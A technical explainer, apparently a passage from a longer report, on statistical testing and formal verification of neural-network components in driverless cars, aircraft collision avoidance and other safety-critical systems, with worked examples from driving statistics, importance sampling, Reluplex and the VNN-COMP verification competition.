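The same arithmetic applies to learned systems such as driverless cars. Deaths in human-driven cars are frequent enough to count but rare per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the US research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause fewer deaths. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on safety architecture for such cars, gives their result as 275 million miles for 95% confidence, against a human rate of about one death per 100 million miles. The formula gives the same distance for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, if nobody dies during the test. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

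| Miles driven without a death | Deaths expected at the human rate | Highest death rate that the record leaves open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.2 | 14 times the human rate |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 2.7 times the human rate |
| 275 million | 3 | the human rate |
| 1 billion | 11 | about a quarter of the human rate |
| 27.5 billion | 300 | a hundredth of the human rate |

By 2020, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues. Human drivers would have had about an 80% chance of covering that distance without a death. So a record with no deaths would have been almost no evidence that the cars were safer in this respect, and a single death would not have shown that they were more dangerous. The same reasoning applies to later totals, although miles driven by earlier versions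 of the software count only if the assessor can justify including them. If a person in the car was ready to take over, the record is evidence about the car and that person together.

Less serious crashes happen more often, so comparing their rates takes far fewer miles. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, or about 20 in 20 million miles. A fleet that had 10 or fewer over the same distance would have strong evidence of doing better, because at the human rate so few crashes would occur only about 1% of the time. The comparison is fair only if both records cover similar roads and weather and count crashes in the same way.

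A low rate of injuries does not establish a low rate of deaths. The two usually go together for human drivers, whose habits affect both. A machine could avoid most ordinary collisions because it never gets tired, yet fail to recognise an overturned lorry and cause a death once in 50 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Over 20 million miles, it would have a 67% chance of killing nobody, and its injury record would look excellent.

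Cars can cover far more distance in simulation. Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion simulated miles by 2020, which would be more than enough for the comparison with human drivers if simulated miles were as good as real ones. But a simulator contains only the hazards that its developers thought of or copied from recorded journeys, and the rare events behind many deaths are the hardest to reproduce. Some companies also reported the average distance between "disengagements", when a human driver takes over from the machine. A more cautious test driver takes over more often in the same car, which shortens that distance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but unsuitable as direct evidence of safety.

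Showing that driverless cars are only somewhat safer than human drivers would take much more than 275 million miles, because deaths will occur and the two death rates will be hard to tell apart. If the cars are truly 20% safer, it would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and driverless cars about 43, and a smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

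Prior evidence can shorten the test. Suppose the developers aim for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers and, before road testing begins, can justify 90% confidence that they have achieved it. According to Zhao, Salako and colleagues' formula, about 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance, would then give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

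If one death occurs during testing, the classical formula would require about 435 million miles in total. The conservative method would require about 1.6 billion, assuming that the best rate any car could achieve is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, as in Zhao, Salako and colleagues' example. Cars that safe would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the tested cars are not that safe, and it removes most of the benefit of the developers' initial confidence.

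## Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Showing a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand by plain failure-free testing takes 30,000 successes in a row, and hardly any of those demands bring a good component near failure. Engineers have several ways to learn more from each test, usually in a simulator, where they can create dangerous situations at will. These methods can require far fewer tests, but each relies on an assumption about where failures occur.

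### Adding up small cells

Dong and colleagues propose a reliability model for networks that sort inputs into classes. They divide the possible inputs into cells, estimate how often each cell comes up in use, and measure what share of each cell the network gets wrong. Then

probability of misclassification = Σ Qᵢ · λᵢ, summed over all cells,

where Qᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell that the network misclassifies. Suppose a network that reads railway signals has only three cells.

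| Cell | Share of inputs in use | Share misclassified | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rain | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Low sun | 0.001 | 0.2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 1 | | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

Low sun causes just over half the failures, though it accounts for only 1 input in 1,000. It is also the easiest cell to measure, because a hundred tests there would show about 20 failures, enough to estimate its contribution at 2 × 10⁻⁴, give or take 0.4 × 10⁻⁴. A hundred tests in clear weather would probably show none, so the error rate there could still be as high as 3%, and the contribution about 70 times the true total. Dividing the inputs into cells therefore reduces the tests needed for rare cells, but common cells still need thousands.

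Dong and colleagues use far smaller cells than these, each containing nearly identical inputs. They rely on an earlier finding that, in real image datasets, images with different correct answers are always some minimum distance apart. Every input in a small enough cell should therefore have the same correct answer. If one image in the cell has a label, a computer can make thousands of slight variations of it and check the network's answers without human help.

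Many cells contain no labelled example. For these, the model uses the network's own majority answer on random inputs from the cell as the correct label. A network that is consistently wrong in such a cell therefore gets a perfect score there.

That may explain why the model's error estimates were lower than the error measured on ordinary test points. Dong and colleagues first tried the model on three artificial problems, in which a network classifies points on a square. For the first problem, the model used 62,500 cells and estimated the error at 0.49%, compared with 1.8% on the test points. The gap was widest for a problem with sparse data (0.83% against 8.0%) and narrowest for one with dense data (0.52% against 0.79%). Dong and colleagues take the low estimate for the first problem as a sign that the network resists small changes to its inputs. But sparse data also leave more cells in which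 the network is checked against its own answers. The published upper bounds look too tight as well. For the first problem, the bound is barely above the estimate, whereas applying the paper's formula to its reported variance gives about 0.9%.

Images are much harder, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and splitting each value's range in two would give more than 10⁵⁹⁰⁰⁰ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a few numbers with another network, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test only a random sample of cells around images they have already collected.

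They applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and then docks, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. For the underwater vehicle, they first drew a fault tree that links a misclassified object to the loss of a safe distance from it, then compressed each camera image to eight numbers. In both studies the estimates stabilised as they sampled more cells. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability of the underwater vehicle's detector. The wheeled robot's detector looked riskier after adversarial training, and its average score on test images fell from 0.99 to 0.80.

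Dong and colleagues say it is still difficult to learn a high-dimensional operational profile from sparse data and to determine the right answer for unlabelled inputs. The image version of their method also ignores uncertainty in the profile. Since every sampled cell surrounds a collected image, a condition missing from the collection has no effect on the estimate.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

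Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common in the test than in use, then corrects for the difference. Testers draw N inputs from a distribution g instead of the operational profile q, and calculate

estimated probability of failure = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ), with w(x) = q(x) ÷ g(x).

As before, f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The weight w corrects the bias. If testers make a case 500 times as common as it is in use, each failure in that case counts as 1/500 of a failure.

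Suppose a braking system meets ice on 1 demand in 1,000, fails on a tenth of those demands, and never fails otherwise. Its probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁴. Measuring that with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which requires about a million tests drawn from the ordinary profile. If testers instead draw half their demands from the ordinary profile and half from ice alone, ice becomes about 500 times as common, and about 1,900 tests give the same precision.

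The saving depends on knowing that ice is the problem. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) states that for the estimate to be right on average, g must give some chance to every case in which the system could fail. If the testers tried only ice, no number of tests would reveal a failure on dry roads.

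Even when g meets this condition, a modest number of tests can give a misleading estimate. Suppose the braking system also fails on 1 in 2,000 demands without ice, for a reason nobody suspects, so that its true probability of failure is 6 × 10⁻⁴. About 950 of the 1,900 tests have no ice, and there is a 62% chance that none of them fails. The testers would then report 10⁻⁴, a sixth of the true figure, and would still calculate a standard error of about 10%. If one of these ice-free tests did fail, it would count as two failures and raise the estimate to nearly twice the true figure.

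Drawing some tests from the ordinary profile, as in this example, is called a defensive mixture. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use one to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability that holds whatever the pattern of failures. If a share α of the tests comes from the targeted distribution, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

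average weighted result + √(2V · ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7 · ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1)(1 − α)),

where V is the variance of the weighted results. Good targeting shrinks V, but the last term remains even if no test fails. At 95% confidence it is at least 8.6/N, compared with 3/N for plain failure-free testing. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁴ would therefore take at least 86,000 tests instead of 30,000.

A sharper formula might reduce the 86,000, but it could not get far below 30,000 without further assumptions. Making some cases more common in a test makes others rarer, and an unsuspected failure could be among the rarer ones. Testers can rely on importance sampling for large savings only if they have good reason to believe they know where the failures are.

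One way to find out is to fit a surrogate, a quick statistical approximation of the system, to the test results so far. DNV describes a workflow for Dietrich and colleagues' method that uses the surrogate to choose new tests near the boundary between success and failure, where each result is most informative. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, a 2023 paper that also uses a surrogate, warns that its sampling method may not work well with many input variables.

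Long simulations create a similar difficulty. Delecki and colleagues study systems that face a new disturbance at every step, such as a gust or a sensor error. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps. If testers make each of 100 disturbances 10% more likely than it is in use, the run's weight is about 1/14,000. Small changes at each step can therefore let a few runs dominate the estimate. To address this, Delecki and colleagues train a network to choose disturbances based on the system's current state. In tests on four systems, their method gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling and older kinds of importance sampling.

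### Reaching a failure in stages

Subset simulation avoids having to guess where failures are by approaching them gradually. Testers need a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between two cars. They choose a series of events F₁, F₂ and so on, each containing the next, such as "the gap fell below 8 metres" and "the gap fell below 4 metres". The last event, Fₘ, is the collision. *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021) gives the formula

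P(failure) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ given F₁) · … · P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁).

Testers usually choose the thresholds from the results. They might start with 1,000 ordinary runs and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. If the largest gap among those 100 is 8 metres, that becomes the first threshold, and the probability of a gap that small is about 0.1. They then make small random changes to the 100 runs to produce 1,000 with gaps below 8 metres, accepting or rejecting each change so that the new runs occur in the same proportions as they would in use. The largest gap among the closest 100 of these becomes the next threshold.

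If the testers do this five times and 100 of the 1,000 runs in the sixth round end in a collision, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.1, or one in a million. If the runs within each round were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match it, compared with about 6,000 here. In practice the runs in a round descend from the same 100, so the error is larger.

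The method uses only a system's inputs and outputs, as *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) points out, so engineers can apply it to a neural network without knowing how the network works. But it relies on some warning before a failure. A car whose camera network suddenly stops detecting a pedestrian may have kept a wide gap until that moment. The first round would probably discard such runs because their gaps were large, and later rounds would concentrate on other kinds of collision.

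*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for systems that have several types of failure. It also warns that the estimate can be substantially wrong if each round has too few samples. Practitioners who took part in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing automated driving, said that carmakers already use similar techniques. They saw the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

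### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish between looking for any failure, looking for the most likely failure, and estimating the total probability of failure. A search for any failure can stop at the first one found, but an estimate of the total has to account for all of them. The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total. For example, if a system has a million distinct ways to fail, each with a probability of about 10⁻⁹, its total failure probability is about 10⁻³.

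The same paper counts a system as safe if a limited search finds no failure or if the estimated probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. The first test is much weaker because the search may miss the cases where the system fails.

Adaptive stress testing is a popular kind of search. A second learning program chooses disturbances, such as errors in a vehicle's estimate of where a nearby car is. Its score is higher if the disturbances cause a collision, and higher still if those disturbances are likely in use.

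In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried this on the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, the adaptive search caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs.

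That percentage measures the opponent's skill, and the truck's own collision rate could be thousands of times lower. The collisions were also nearly all alike. Warner and colleagues compared the search with a method that trains a model of the type used to generate images to produce disturbances, keeping the most dangerous 30% from each round for the next. This method caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more likely and more varied. Braking could not have prevented four of the nine, so those four provide little evidence about the planner's quality.

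*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) scores such methods separately on how many failures they produce and on how much of the true range of failures they cover. Measuring coverage requires a large reference set of failures, which usually has to come from plain sampling.

Public driving tests often leave out frequency as well. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a widely used simulated benchmark, for adding up failures in ordinary and critical situations without relating the number of tests of each kind to how often those situations occur on real roads. A low failure count on such a benchmark may help compare two systems, but it can't support a claim about failures per hour.

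### How far recent estimates have reached

The smallest failure probability in the recent studies came from brute-force simulation. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) simulated roughly 800 million junction crossings by a car with a simple rule-based driver, over three weeks, to collect a reference set of about 5,000 collisions. This requires a very fast simulator. At the speed of Warner and colleagues' truck simulations, the same number of runs would take nearly 1,200 years.

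Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a cruise-control system and a small drone. For the cruise control, they started from a set of speeds and distances that a simple model had marked as safe, assuming braking at 8 metres per second squared. They then simulated gentler braking, at 3 metres per second squared, which produced collisions near the edge of the set. Running ten times as many tests brought their bound about ten times closer to the true value, compared with about three times for plain sampling. The advantage was small for the drone, which had to keep its height within limits. The surrogate had missed some of the failures, and after a million runs the bound was 1.38%, against 1.43% from plain sampling.

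*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained to choose control-rod movements that bring a simulated nuclear reactor to a target power. After training on 100,000 examples, the model came within 1% of the target in 92% of 2,000 runs, compared with 6% after training on 1,000. No run missed by more than 10%. The test covered a single control move in normal conditions, without sensor faults, and Lee and colleagues say the model is not a safety solution on its own.

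| System | Method | Runs | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a simple driver, at a junction | Plain sampling | about 800 million | about 6 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per run | *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* |
| Commercial truck, car cutting in | Plain sampling | 2,000 | no collisions, which supports a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻³ | Warner and colleagues |
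| Cruise control | Plain sampling, for reference | 100 million | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | Dietrich and colleagues |
| Drone | Importance sampling | 1 million | at most 1.38 × 10⁻² | Dietrich and colleagues |
| Reactor power control | Plain sampling | 2,000 | no error above 10%, which supports a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻³ | Lee and colleagues |

(The limits for the truck and the reactor come from the failure-free formula at 95% confidence. The drone's bound has a confidence of 99.9999%.)

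Sitorus and colleagues trained an opponent to steer several ships towards one with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The opponent learned to cause collisions in different traffic situations, and could be made effective against another version of the system. This can help find weaknesses before a ship sails, but it doesn't show how often the ship would collide in ordinary traffic.

### When the simulator or the profile is wrong

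All these figures describe a simulated system under an assumed operational profile. The main objection is that a very precise estimate for the simulator may be far from the true value for the real system. DNV accepts this and calls the resulting claims conditional.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the simulator matters. Let s be the chance that, on a real demand, the system fails although the simulator would have shown a success. Then

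real probability of failure ≤ simulated probability of failure + s.

To claim a limit of 10⁻⁴, engineers must show that s is smaller than that. If their only evidence were a comparison between simulated and real trials, they would need about 30,000 real trials without such a disagreement, as many as plain testing needs. A simulator therefore reduces real testing only if engineers have other reasons to trust it. Those reasons are probably easier to find for the flow of coolant through a pipe, where the physics is well known, than for pedestrians crossing a street. They are harder to check when a simulator combines sealed models from several suppliers, as in Sitorus and colleagues' ship.

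Dong and colleagues would accept simulation as evidence if the developers can justify its realism, cover enough scenarios, and check it with at least some real-world testing. These conditions are sensible, but they don't give a value for s.

An error in the assumed profile can distort the estimate just as much. If the profile misplaces 1 demand in 1,000, the estimate could be wrong by up to 10⁻³. Conditional value at risk can allow for cases that are several times as common as engineers assumed. But it does not help with a case they left out, because that case has an assumed probability of zero, which stays zero however much it is multiplied.

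Another approach is to assume the worst conditions that the specification allows. Warner and colleagues used the largest position errors that a sensor could make while meeting its requirement, instead of measuring a real sensor's errors, reasoning that a better sensor should be at least as safe. This reasoning is convincing if danger grows steadily with the size of the error. However, their model scatters errors evenly around the true position, and they acknowledge that real sensor errors are often skewed. Small errors that are always in the same direction might be more dangerous than larger ones that average out.

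Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile once the system is in service, using its actual inputs and a method that detects sudden changes. Updating can correct the estimate for conditions that turn out to be more common than expected, although by then the system is already exposed to them. Dong and colleagues also cite 2017 work by Bishop and Povyakalo on conservative bounds for systems whose test and operational profiles differ.

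## Proving properties of a neural network

However many demands a component passes in a test, it may still fail on one that nobody tried. Formal verification also covers the untried inputs, by proving that a network meets a stated property for every input in a defined set. The user supplies a network N, a set of inputs S and a required property of the outputs. A program known as a verifier then tries to show that

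for every x in S, N(x) has the property.

Verification can end in a proof, a counterexample (an input in S for which the property fails) or no answer, usually because time ran out. A proof guarantees the property for every input in S, including inputs too rare to turn up in testing.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks rely on a simple operation called ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The following network has one input, two ReLU nodes and one output:

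y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that y stays below 1.5. Testing a million values of x would not prove this, because infinitely many others would remain untested.

Bound propagation passes the whole input range through the network at once. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x. Each ReLU node then outputs a number between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because y is the absolute value of x. The bound is too high because the calculation allows both nodes to output 1 for the same input, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. A bound of 2 doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, since no input produces 2.

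Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, −x is never positive, so the second node gives 0 and y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first node gives 0 and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so y is always below 1.5. Branch and bound applies this procedure on a larger scale. The verifier calculates bounds, splits any piece they leave undecided, and repeats.

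Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, this gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is the exact upper bound, without any splitting. Keeping the bounds as formulas in x instead of plain numbers preserves the link between the two nodes.

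Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, but some slopes give tighter bounds than others. Slopes of 1 and 0 for the two nodes give y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1, while equal slopes give the correct answer, y ≥ 0. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, improves its bounds by gradient ascent, a step-by-step search similar to the one used in training. The verifier combines this with branch and bound, because small errors at each layer of a deep network add up and make even good bounds loose.

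### Why the cost can explode

If the bounds on a ReLU node's input allow both positive and negative values, the verifier may have to try both cases. With n such nodes there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes.

Splitting the inputs instead works only if there are few of them. With five inputs, halving each range four times gives about a million pieces. An image has far too many values for this, the same obstacle Dong and colleagues met when they divided images into cells. The French verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs for small problems and nodes for larger ReLU networks.

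No clever algorithm is likely to remove the difficulty altogether. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They did so by turning logic puzzles into networks. If a, b and c are each 1 for true or 0 for false, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. Enough of these pieces can represent any puzzle of a standard type, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

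Real networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that after they had split about a tenth of the ReLU nodes, bounds often made it unnecessary to split the rest.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft to carry on ("clear of conflict") or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Its developers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. A set of 45 neural networks, taking up less than 3 megabytes, could replace the table.

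Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six layers. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of the five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will reach the same height.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, searches for an input that violates the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear equations and inequalities, by letting values break the ReLU rule temporarily and then repairing them. In their worked example, which uses the two-node network above, Reluplex checks whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at 0. Since y is too low, Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which requires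 the first node to give 0.5. That node's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second node now receives −0.5 and gives 0, as the rule requires, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting either node. In the main experiments, it split a node only after repairing it five times. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property, so the property is proved.

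| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 11 hours |
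| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the difference in height is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the difference in height is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Reluplex also proved three other properties, each for one network. The violation in the last row was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already suggested this, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row revealed a mistake in the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable.

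The cases that Reluplex settled took about ten days of computing in total. The verification competition now uses 186 cases based on the same ten properties and allows 116 seconds for each. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them, including those that Reluplex could not settle, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in 47. α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds for most. It ran on a graphics processor, so part of the speedup comes from hardware, but much of it probably comes from better bounds.

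### What verifiers can do now

The competition has run every year since 2020. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 24 sets, with 3,373 cases in all. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved 79%. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets.

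| Networks | Parameters | Time per case | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Electricity grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 minutes | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
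| VGG-16, for large photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every case for the largest network, VGG-16, but some of those cases allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their designers removed the easy cases in advance. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign cases.

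α,β-CROWN's overall solve rate of 94% depends heavily on which problems people submitted. Almost a third of the cases concern two tiny networks that sort sentences into two classes. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these cases and 91% of the rest. It solved 63% of a set of 60 cases that researchers chose to be challenging, which came from image networks trained to be easy to verify.

### Mistakes in the verifiers

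A verifier is a complicated program, and eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or a counterexample that failed the organisers' check. One unfinished tool had 955 such results, mainly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

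These counts cover only the mistakes that somebody could catch. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but the organisers generally accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, got credit for 204 claims that a property holds. It only samples inputs and searches near the extremes, so its developer describes such claims as "high-confidence but unsound".

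The vision transformer results show how this can mislead. ACT, which came tenth overall, received full marks for proving all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This might be a real advance, but ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. The designers of these cases had removed nearly all those with counterexamples, so a tool that always reported a proof would also have scored close to 100%. They warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

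Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 92% of the cases, with no known errors. That competition record is encouraging, but a safety regulator would want further evidence that each proof is correct.

One solution is for the verifier to write its proof in a form that a much smaller program can check. The checker could be simple enough to assure by conventional methods, and then nobody would need to trust the verifier. Katz and colleagues proposed this in 2017, and the competition's organisers describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, engineers can run two verifiers on the same problem, though this helps less if the two share code, as α,β-CROWN and one of its competitors do.

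### When computer arithmetic differs from the mathematics

Most verifiers use a model of the network in exact arithmetic, but the computers that run the network round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting first and then adding gives the correct answer, 1. Two computers that add a network's terms in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs, and a property that holds in exact arithmetic may fail on one of them.

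The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. Reluplex regularly measured its accumulated error and recalculated when it exceeded one part in a million, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this didn't guarantee a correct result.

Rounding also led to conflicting results in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the original conditions, without any tolerance, when the organisers run the network on a fixed version of standard software. Ladner and colleagues note that even this rule settles borderline cases only for that software.

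Engineers can leave a margin for rounding error. If rounding can change y by at most 0.001, proving that y stays below 1.499 in exact arithmetic guarantees that the computed value stays below 1.5. They must still show that the error cannot exceed 0.001 on the computer that will run the network. PyRAT's developers say that the tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. This objection seems the easiest to answer, as long as the property holds with some margin.

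### Randomised smoothing

Many image networks are too large for a verifier to handle unless the permitted changes are tiny. Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee, but it works for a classifier of any size because it uses only the network's answers. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the network answers "person" for a noisy copy of the image. Suppose somebody then alters the image by an amount r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. The probability of "person" for noisy copies of the altered image is at least

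Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Person" still wins the vote if this is more than a half, which is certain when

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, most noisy copies of one image are nearly as likely to come from the other, so the network's answers can't change much on average.

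Nobody knows p exactly, so the guarantee comes with a level of confidence. If the network answers "person" for all of 1,000 noisy copies, the formula for failure-free testing gives 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993. With σ at 0.25, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, the vote is then safe against any change smaller than 0.62. In a photograph with 3,072 values, every value could change by about 1% of that scale. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit only to 0.95. Requiring more confidence lowers the limit only slightly, to 0.55 for 1,000 copies and a one-in-a-million chance of error.

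The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network's answer to the unaltered image. Using 1,000 copies of each picture from a camera that takes ten a second would require 10,000 runs of the network every second. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes, but it also hides detail and makes the network less accurate. The guarantee also covers only small alterations to pixels, which may not be what endangers people.

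### What nobody can specify

A verifier can't prove that a network recognises people, because nobody can specify a person in pixels. Even where a specification exists, a proof shows only that the network meets it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can in principle check this with perfect accuracy. But such a check can't make up for a missing or mistaken requirement.

For image networks, researchers usually prove only local robustness. They take an image that a person has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than a small limit. The proof covers a vast number of images, but all of them look almost identical to the original, so it does not extend to another photograph of the same subject.

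The usual summary of such proofs is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove robustness. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image networks trained with such proofs in mind. One of them, for the CIFAR-10 photographs, classified 85.4% of unaltered images correctly. For changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step colour scale, its certified accuracy was 60.3%, and the verifier ran out of time on another 14.3%. Its true accuracy under the worst such changes must therefore lie between 60.3% and 74.6%. This range is more informative than the result of an attack, which gives only an upper bound on accuracy. But certified accuracy is an average over test images, which may not represent actual use.

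Small changes to pixels are also a poor model of most physical hazards. If a pedestrian steps sideways or the sun comes out, thousands of pixels change by far more than 2 steps. To be more realistic, one set of problems in the competition moves a simulated camera around a room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases, but in each the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Covering one metre of movement in a single direction would take about 50,000 such proofs.

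### Putting a model of the camera into the proof

Researchers can describe realistic changes by adding a second network that generates images. In one set of competition problems, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces the image the camera would capture. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine verifiers solved all 60 cases, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

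This also makes the property easier to state, because the proof can relate the aircraft's true position directly to the steering command without defining a taxiway in pixels. In a similar set of problems, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the property is that a second network estimates that distance to within a tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved the property in eight of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

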